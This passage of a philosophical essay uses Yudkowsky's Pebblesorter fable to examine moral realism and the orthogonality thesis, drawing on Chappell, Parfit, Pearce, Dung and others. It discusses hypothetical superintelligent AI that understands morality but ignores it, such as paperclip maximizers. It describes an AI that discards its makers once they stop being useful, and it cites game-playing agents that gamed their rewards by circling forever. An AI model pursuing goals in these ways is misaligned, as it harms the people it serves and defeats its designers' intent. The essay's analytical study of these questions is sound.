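We could state the further question as whose word better fits the natural divisions of the world. That test would favor the Pebblesorters, since "prime" is much easier to define than "right", but Eklund rejects it with an example about food. Suppose everything that one community calls "tasty" contains a particular chemical, while what another community calls "tasty" follows no such simple pattern. That wouldn't show that the first community has better taste. Likewise, the fact that "prime" is easier to define is no reason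 to save the heap.

Another way out is to deny that words with the same role in two communities could apply to different acts. Eklund describes Ralph Wedgwood's theory that the role of the most basic "ought" in deciding what to do completely determines what it refers to. If so, the visitor and the Pebblesorter mean the same thing when they conclude what they ought to do at the river, and at least one of them is wrong. The theory works only if practical reasoning has a goal of its own that makes some preferences correct and others mistaken. A human and a Pebblesorter would probably have different ideas about what that goal is.

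## Does the story beg the question against moral realists?

An argument begs the question when it assumes, openly or tacitly, the conclusion that it is meant to support. A moral realist has some reason to suspect the fable of this. Yudkowsky picked an activity that almost no reader thinks worthwhile, gave it the trappings of morality, and left readers to notice the resemblance. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* contains no explicit argument about realism, so anyone who wants to check the argument has to write it out first. A fair version would be:

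1. Which heaps are correct is an objective fact.
2. A mind can know such facts and not be moved by them.
3. Morality stands to humans as the correctness of heaps stands to the Pebblesorters.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence could know all about morality and not be moved by it.

The arithmetic supports the first claim, and readers who notice the primes without wanting to sort pebbles are evidence for the second. The argument depends mostly on the comparison between morality and heaps.

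### Where the comparison comes from

The narrator never mentions humans or morality, so the story contains no argument that human morality is like the Pebblesorters' standard for heaps. Readers make the comparison themselves because Pebblesorter history is so familiar, with its wars of principle, its cynics and its embarrassment about what earlier generations admired. But human history would probably look like this even if moral realism were true, with people slowly finding out what is worth doing and quarrelling along the way. The resemblance extends to nearly everything except the point in dispute, which is whether a mind that ignores the standard is ignoring a good reason.

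Readers also know about the heaps without caring about them, but they think heaps don't matter. A realist who thinks that a child's pain gives everyone a reason to help will say that not caring about the pain is different from not caring about heaps, and nothing in the story counts against this.

Yudkowsky did argue for something like the comparison elsewhere. He said that if we consider all the minds a trillion bits could describe, a claim that every one of them would accept some argument has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. One Less Wrong reader objected that a large number of cases doesn't make a general claim false, since there are also an enormous number of possible DNA sequences and all of them contain hydrogen. A realist may likewise think that responding to reasons is part of what makes a mind rational, and counting possible minds won't show otherwise.

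His better argument is that engineers could build a counterexample, a program that works out which action would lead to the most paperclips and then takes it. Few realists deny that such a machine is possible, but they describe it in very different ways.

| What the realist holds | Could a superintelligence know morality and ignore it? | What would be wrong with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral facts need not motivate | Yes | It would act wrongly, though perhaps not irrationally |
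| Reason itself binds every agent | Only by failing to be fully rational | It would be inconsistent |
| Some aims are contrary to reason | Yes | Its aims would be irrational, however consistent |
| Fully understanding suffering means being moved by it | No | It would be ignorant of what suffering is like |
| Morality consists of terms for cooperation | Yes, if it didn't need anyone's cooperation | Possibly nothing |

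### Facts that need not move anyone

The first kind of realist can accept the whole argument. One of them explained on Less Wrong that realism is the claim that certain agents have obligations, whatever they want and whether or not they feel motivated to meet them. It isn't a theory about what various minds find compelling. On this view, a superintelligence could know that torture is wrong and torture people anyway, and it would still be acting wrongly.

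This is not a fringe position. Leonard Dung's 2024 paper *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 percent of the specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism. About 45 percent leaned toward externalism, the view that a person can sincerely judge an act to be right without having any motivation to do it, and 41 percent leaned toward internalism, which denies this. So at least 24 percent must have been realists who didn't favor internalism.

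The fable seems to pose a bigger problem for realists who are also internalists, since on their view a superintelligence that learned the moral truths would want to act on them. Häggström thought this combination of views would undermine the orthogonality thesis. Dung replies that this misunderstands internalism, which is a claim about when we may say that someone has made a moral judgment. It doesn't predict what will happen inside a machine that learns enough ethics.

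He asks us to imagine a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow any of it. Strict internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they say the professor isn't sincerely judging anything to be right and is only using the word as other people use it. They would say the same about a superintelligence that announced that killing is wrong but kept turning people into paperclips, a reply Dung calls "not comforting."

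A Pebblesorter could be an internalist about heaps, holding that anyone who sincerely judges a heap correct has some motivation to build it. If she met a human who could list every prime below a thousand but had no interest in sorting pebbles, she would conclude that the human didn't really mean "correct", but her conclusion wouldn't motivate the human to sort.

Dung also notes that many internalists hold only a weaker view, that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. We cannot assume that a machine would be either.

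### Kant and the Pebblesorters

Immanuel Kant thought that moral rules bind every rational being, whatever it wants. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard developed a modern version of his argument that starts from how people deliberate. Someone who feels drawn to a goal can step back and ask whether to pursue it. If she decides to, she treats the goal as worth pursuing because she has chosen it, which commits her to valuing her own capacity to choose. Other people have the same capacity, so she can't consistently value hers and treat theirs as worthless.

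If this argument is sound, it applies to the Pebblesorters, because they deliberate. A Pebblesorter who lets a child drown to save a heap would then be violating a commitment of her own, even though she has never noticed it. The Pebblesorters could have this commitment without feeling it, since they also went three thousand years without noticing that correct heaps are prime. The fable helps the Kantian here by showing how a civilization can miss what follows from its own practices.

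It is doubtful that a Pebblesorter who values her own capacity to choose must also value everyone else's. She might say that she values hers only because it leads to correct heaps, and that a human's doesn't lead to them. She would then be applying the same principle to everyone, including herself. Kantians have answers to this, but even philosophers sympathetic to Kantianism disagree about those answers.

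Biko's AI is an even harder case for the Kantian, because it predicts outcomes and scores them, and may never consider whether heaps of 91 are worth making. A Kantian can say that the machine is therefore not an agent in the relevant sense and no more violates a moral rule than a flood does. One Less Wrong commenter argued similarly that he was talking about rational minds, while Yudkowsky was talking about physically possible ones. He thought that rational Pebblesorters who could find no good reason for sorting would come to see it as silly, just as someone may collect stamps for years and then decide that it was pointless. He may be right about minds that are rational in his sense, but a machine that isn't can still harm people.

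### Future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit and Chappell take a position between these. They allow that an agent could consistently pursue strange aims, but they call some of those aims contrary to reason. Parfit's example was a man who doesn't mind the prospect of pain if it will fall on a Tuesday. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* applies this example to AI. It argues that the man, if he were fully rational, would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and that a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann should be able to see such things too.

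Sharon Street, whose Darwinian argument against realism came up earlier, defended the man. Since she ties reasons to what an agent values, she has to allow that a sufficiently coherent eccentric makes no mistake. Chappell sets out her defense and replies to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street distinguished two ways of filling in the story:

- The man's indifference covers only future Tuesdays, and disappears at midnight on Monday. He is then at war with himself. On Monday he schedules an agonizing operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to cancel it.
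- The man doesn't mind Tuesday's pains even while he is having them. Street calls this character Indy. He keeps calm through the pain, rather like a monk walking on hot coals, and doesn't seem so irrational once we picture him in detail.

Chappell thinks Indy's case is different from indifference to Tuesdays as such. If Indy were in a dungeon with no calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. His preferences seem to follow how the pain feels, and it is sensible to schedule an operation for a day when it won't feel so bad. To test indifference to Tuesdays as such, Chappell imagines a man whose pains feel the same all week. The man must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, with the experimenters making him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday.

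A man who is truly indifferent to Tuesdays would choose the intense suffering, and if Indy does so, he no longer looks reasonable. Choosing the moderate suffering would show that he was never indifferent to Tuesdays. Chappell concludes that true indifference to Tuesdays seems as irrational as ever.

In *Debate*, an online discussion of moral realism, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) opens with more cases of this kind. One person wants to eat a car, knowing that it will hurt and bring no enjoyment. A four-year-old will accept great future agony to have a triangular cookie. Anyone who thinks reasons depend only on what people care about has to say that these two aren't being irrational if they know the facts. Bentham's Bulldog finds that conclusion "completely nuts".

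These examples are persuasive, but they may not show much about the Pebblesorters. All of them involve people who will suffer for their own choices. Chappell's man will spend Tuesday regretting his, but the Pebblesorter at the river will be glad about her heap of 103 for the rest of her life. To call her irrational, a realist must also claim that somebody else's suffering gives her a reason too, and someone could be sure that Chappell's man is irrational and still doubt that claim.

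Parfit, Chappell and Street could all accept that a superintelligence might know everything about morality and ignore it. They disagree only about how to assess such an agent. Parfit and Chappell would say that it was making a mistake about what to want.

### Is a single-minded maximizer intelligent?

In August 2008, the month Yudkowsky published the fable, Chappell objected to the word "superintelligent". He held that morality consists of standards common to all fully reasonable agents. A reader named Carl asked him about a superintelligent machine that maximizes pencils and understands human ethics better than any philosopher. Carl said that if Chappell called this machine unreasonable, he would still have to explain why anyone should care about being "reasonable" in that sense, other than because it was the standard of Chappell, his culture or his species.

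Chappell answered that he was treating "reasonable" as a basic idea that nobody can define in simpler terms, not defining it to suit himself. He proposed that it implies certain moral norms. These probably weren't his own norms, he said, since he was presumably not fully reasonable, but he was trying to live up to them without always knowing what they were.

Chappell then pointed out that Carl's own words were just as evaluative, since calling a mind "superintelligent" or crediting it with "superhuman understanding" means saying that it thinks well. He regarded reasonableness as part of intelligence, and certainly as part of understanding, so he didn't see how either term could apply to something that cared only about pencils.

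Carl might have meant only that the machine was good at choosing means to its ends and at updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Chappell replied that a mind could do both perfectly and still think terribly. Bayes' rule specifies how to revise starting assumptions but not which ones to start with. A mind that started by assuming that the future will be unlike the past could update faultlessly and still expect the sun not to rise. Everyone calls that unreasonable, so good thinking must involve more than updating and choosing means. Chappell thought that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that some facts about what is reasonable have no further explanation.

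Most Pebblesorters would sympathize, since they call a mind stupid if it favors heaps of 8. They also infer that such a mind would be too stupid to be a threat, which Chappell's argument doesn't support. A machine that could outwit every army on the planet would be dangerous whether or not it deserved the word "intelligent". Intelligence in a narrower sense, covering prediction and planning, is enough for the danger. Müller and Cannon later made Chappell's complaint in academic form, arguing that the case for AI catastrophe uses two senses of "intelligence", and Häggström replied that the narrower sense is enough.

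Chappell was right about the starting assumptions, though, and they affect what the narrower sense of intelligence has to include. A machine that expected quarries to be empty because they had always been full of stone wouldn't collect many pebbles. A dangerous machine needs whatever helps it achieve its goals. That includes sensible expectations about the world as well as skill at updating and planning, but it is hard to see why it would include a wish to relieve suffering.

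A few years later, another reader pressed Chappell on what use his idea of reasonableness was. The reader imagined an agent that wants to write the first thousand Fibonacci numbers on the Moon in digits a mile high, leaving out the 137th. (Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it.) If Chappell told the agent that the omission was arbitrary, it would ignore him, because listening wouldn't help it write the numbers. Chappell didn't expect to persuade it. He had already called it "obviously false" that all agents will come to share human values. By "irrational" he meant the ordinary criticism people make when they call a decision crazy or foolish, and a criticism can be correct even if its target never accepts it.

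### Can anyone understand agony and not mind it?

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use technology to abolish suffering, rejects a point the others accept. In a long argument on Less Wrong in 2013, he claimed that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it". In his view, agony is disturbing by nature, and a machine that knew every fact about nerves and behavior but not how agony feels would be ignorant of something real. Pearce thought that learning how agony feels would be too momentous to leave the machine's goals unchanged.

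Pearce's argument directly challenges the comparison with heaps. There is nothing it is like to be a heap of 91, so a mind that knows the number of pebbles isn't missing anything. According to Pearce, knowing what it is like to be a person on fire takes more than information. He pointed out that some patients with damaged nerves suffer intensely although their pain no longer signals any injury, so the suffering can't just be information about the body. He also doubted that anyone could grasp what unbearable agony is like and still find it more rewarding to add another paperclip.

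Several readers replied that Pearce was using "understand" to mean both the ability to model and predict what suffering people will do and empathy, which involves suffering along with them. If understanding has to include empathy, a paperclip maximizer doesn't understand suffering, but it could still predict people perfectly well. One reader concluded that Pearce disagreed with everyone else only about what the word means.

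That seems too quick. If there is something that agony is like, a mind that has never felt it lacks some knowledge, and it would be odd to call that mind all-knowing about suffering. Pearce's view has more serious difficulty getting from a motive to end one's own agony to a motive to end other people's. Suppose the machine learns what agony is like by producing some in itself. It then has a strong motive to end that agony, and the easiest way is to stop producing it. Nothing so far gives it a motive to end anyone else's. People who have been in great pain know what it is like, and some of them inflict it on others.

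Pearce answered that a complete superintelligence would have access to all first-person points of view and weigh them impartially. A mind that did so would care about other people's pain as much as its own. But impartial weighing is already a large part of morality, and Pearce needs a reason why access would lead to it. He acknowledged that he was "making a lot of contestable assumptions". Yudkowsky complained that Pearce never explained, step by step, how happiness or suffering would come to control the decisions of a mind built to make paperclips.

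### Morality as terms of cooperation

A realist could also say that morality consists of the terms on which agents with different aims can live together. There are objective facts about which arrangements leave everyone better off than fighting, and an agent doesn't have to be kind to see why they are worth accepting. A Pebblesorter who protects human children in exchange for gravel would be acting on such terms.

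A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* described justice as what the parties to a dispute could agree on. The commenter admitted that they might not be able to agree on anything, but thought this unlikely among humans because their minds are so similar. On this view, psychopaths just aren't interested in justice, rather than having their own kind of it. With aliens, the commenter allowed, "it may be simply that no justice is to be had there."

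Another commenter applied the idea to an AI that the Pebblesorters might build to win a war, with orders to protect only their heaps. The AI would soon work out that a single Pebblesorter has more strategic value than any heap, because Pebblesorters can defend heaps and build new ones. So it would protect the Pebblesorters without being told to. The commenter saw this as the beginning of an absolute morality, since anyone who chooses badly what to protect will lose what they care about.

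This argument is stronger than it may look, because it doesn't require the machine to care about anyone. But it protects the Pebblesorters only as long as they are useful. Once the machine can build better guards and sorters, it would do more for the heaps by using the Pebblesorters' food, land and bodies for something else. People nobody needs have always been in this position with the powerful, and most of us think morality protects them in particular.

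Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which greater intelligence might make an AI treat people well. It might find cooperation useful, become lastingly disposed to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each either insufficient or unlikely unless the designers deliberately bring it about.

### People who reject induction

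Realists often answer doubts about moral facts by pointing to facts about what it is reasonable to believe. The Anti-Inductors of *No License To Be Human*, who expect the future to reverse the past, are a good test of this answer because they can examine their own reasoning and approve of it, just as the Pebblesorters approve of theirs. Yudkowsky dismissed their view: "they're wrong, I'm right." He thought a completely broken mind has no sound part with which to repair the rest, whereas humans happened to start with an "epistemic gift", a rough but workable instinct for induction.

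He wrote in the same essay that humans had received a "moral gift", since they started out interested in happiness and not only in heaps. But he played down the gift, saying it looks wonderful only from within morality.

Chappell asked in the comments whether the same deflating remarks applied to the epistemic gift. If they do, then "good reasoning" is just a name for the way we reason, and when Yudkowsky calls the Anti-Inductors wrong, he is only saying that they reason differently. If the remarks don't apply, then the Anti-Inductors are making a kind of mistake that the Pebblesorters are not, and there are facts about how one ought to think that don't depend on how anyone does think. Someone who accepts those facts can hardly dismiss facts about what one ought to want just because they would be strange.

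An obvious difference is that the Anti-Inductors will fail to get what they themselves want. If they want a good dinner, they will avoid every restaurant that has served them one. A Pebblesorter who ignores drowning children still gets the heaps she wants. Yvain made a related point with a joke he credited to the lawyer Clarence Darrow, who said he was glad he hated spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he hated it. Yvain thought that whether induction works depends on how the world works, while whether spinach is bad depends only on Darrow's tastes.

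Peter Wildeford defended this difference against Chappell in the 2025 discussion that Bentham's Bulldog started. Chappell had said that some goals, such as promoting happiness, are more warranted than others, just as some beliefs are. Wildeford replied that belief comes with the goal of representing reality accurately, which gives us a standard for judging beliefs. He asked what standard could show that one ultimate goal is better than another. He said that the rules of chess are real but don't prove that there is "One True Game".

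Chappell's answer used an old puzzle about emeralds. Something is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2030, or blue and first observed later. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. We expect emeralds first observed in 2031 to be green, while someone who thinks in terms of grue expects them to be blue. Both want accurate beliefs and both are extending a pattern that has held without exception, so wanting the truth doesn't determine which pattern to extend. Chappell added that even if those emeralds turned out to be blue, expecting this in 2025 would still have been unreasonable. So what makes a belief unreasonable can't simply be that it turns out false.

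Wildeford accepted that whether a belief is "reasonable" also depends on a goal, but said that nobody can debate the matter without relying on standards of reasoning. People can, however, describe a world with quite different moral standards without contradicting themselves, as Yudkowsky does in the fable.

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane raises a doubt that affects both sides. In *Epistemic Non-Factualism and Methodology*, he argues that settling all the facts, including the facts about which beliefs are justified, doesn't settle what to believe. He describes this as a more radical version of G. E. Moore's open question argument, which holds that whatever natural property a thing has, one can still sensibly ask whether it is good. An Anti-Inductor could agree that induction is "justified", as humans use the word, and ask why she should believe what is justified. If Clarke-Doane is right,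 she and the Pebblesorter are in much the same position after all, because each can accept every fact we show them and carry on as before.

The comparison with induction shows what is wrong with using the fable to refute realism. One could write a similar story about a species that expects the sun to rise, assumes that every intelligent mind would expect the same, and accidentally builds an Anti-Inductor. Readers wouldn't conclude that expecting the sun to rise is only a local custom. The possibility of a mind that ignores a standard doesn't prove that the standard has no authority over that mind. Realists still have to argue that moral standards have such authority.

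It also gives realists no reason to worry less about AI. An engineer who accidentally built an Anti-Inductor would notice within minutes, because it couldn't do anything right, but they might not notice that a machine had terrible aims, since it could still do everything well.

### Primes and moral truths

Bentham's Bulldog compares moral knowledge with mathematics, using primes as the example. Evolution didn't select our ancestors for advanced arithmetic, but it made them clever enough that their descendants could work out that there are infinitely many primes. He thinks people discovered moral truths in the same way. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* extends the point to machines, arguing that an AI capable of taking over the world would have to know a good deal of mathematics, and that a mind able to discover mathematical facts could discover moral ones too.

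A Pebblesorter could follow the proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof starts with any finite list of correct heaps, multiplies their sizes together and adds one pebble. Dividing the result by any size on the list leaves one pebble over, so the new heap is either correct itself or divisible by a correct size that isn't on the list. The list is therefore incomplete. A Pebblesorter would presumably be overjoyed to learn that there will always be more correct heaps to build. A human can follow the same steps and reach the same conclusion but be indifferent to it. Intelligence explains how they both know the conclusion, but it doesn't explain why only the Pebblesorter is overjoyed.

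One participant in the argument over Chappell's view doubted that morality resembles arithmetic even as a body of knowledge. Nearly everyone accepts the same basic axioms about whole numbers, and much follows from them, but hardly anyone agrees on how to weigh pain against pleasure, or one person's agony against the annoyance of thousands. The first participant would expect the two subjects to look more alike if objective morality existed. Another replied that any usable list of axioms leaves some statements about whole numbers undecided, yet people still think they are all talking about the same numbers. That is a fair reply to someone who demands a complete moral theory, but it doesn't explain why ethics has so few agreed starting points.

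The same essay notes that people most often defend the orthogonality thesis by saying that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer. The fable gives a reason to distrust such arguments, since Biko's followers could easily imagine that 91 was correct even though that was impossible. Pearce can fairly object that picturing a mind that knows everything about suffering and feels nothing doesn't show that such a mind could exist. To show that a paperclip maximizer is possible, one has to argue from how it could be built, as Armstrong and others do.

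### Smarter minds and the Pebblesorters' evidence

The fable is therefore a poor disproof of moral realism. Realists who think that moral facts need not motivate anyone can accept everything it proves. For other realists, the fable relies on a comparison that they reject and that nothing in the plot supports.

The story works much better against the Pebblesorters' own argument that smarter minds will keep making smarter heaps because they always have. People reason this way about morality too. Dung's summary for general readers, *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, begins with the best evidence for this view. Someone who reasons and learns better in general should also reason better about ethics, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has observed that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception.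 In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett think that many people tacitly make a similar assumption about AI, expecting systems that perform better to be safer too.

The Pebblesorters had equally good evidence about heaps. Their record of progress was real, but it gave them no reason to expect anything of a machine, because everyone in the record already wanted correct heaps. Aaronson's example has the same weakness, since the scientists he has in mind were humans with human upbringings. The story doesn't beg the question here, because a realist can accept all of this without giving up anything. The argument concerns only what we can infer from a trend within one species about a different kind of mind.

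The story leaves open whether intelligence and morality are connected in some other way. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to notice what matters ethically and learning to notice what matters for knowledge may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If so, a machine that developed high general intelligence might also develop ethical sensitivity, which would be hard to remove without damaging the rest. Dung answers that being sensitive to ethical considerations is different from wanting to act on them. He says that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a mind can't acquire certain abilities unless it has certain goals.

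Experience with AI so far suggests that a system can pursue a pointless goal with great skill. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever brings it the most reward, and almost any reward will work. Systems that play video games, for example, have learned to collect points by skillfully going around in circles forever. But Dung calls it an open question whether developers could train the much wider abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward, or whether such abilities would put some limits on its goals.
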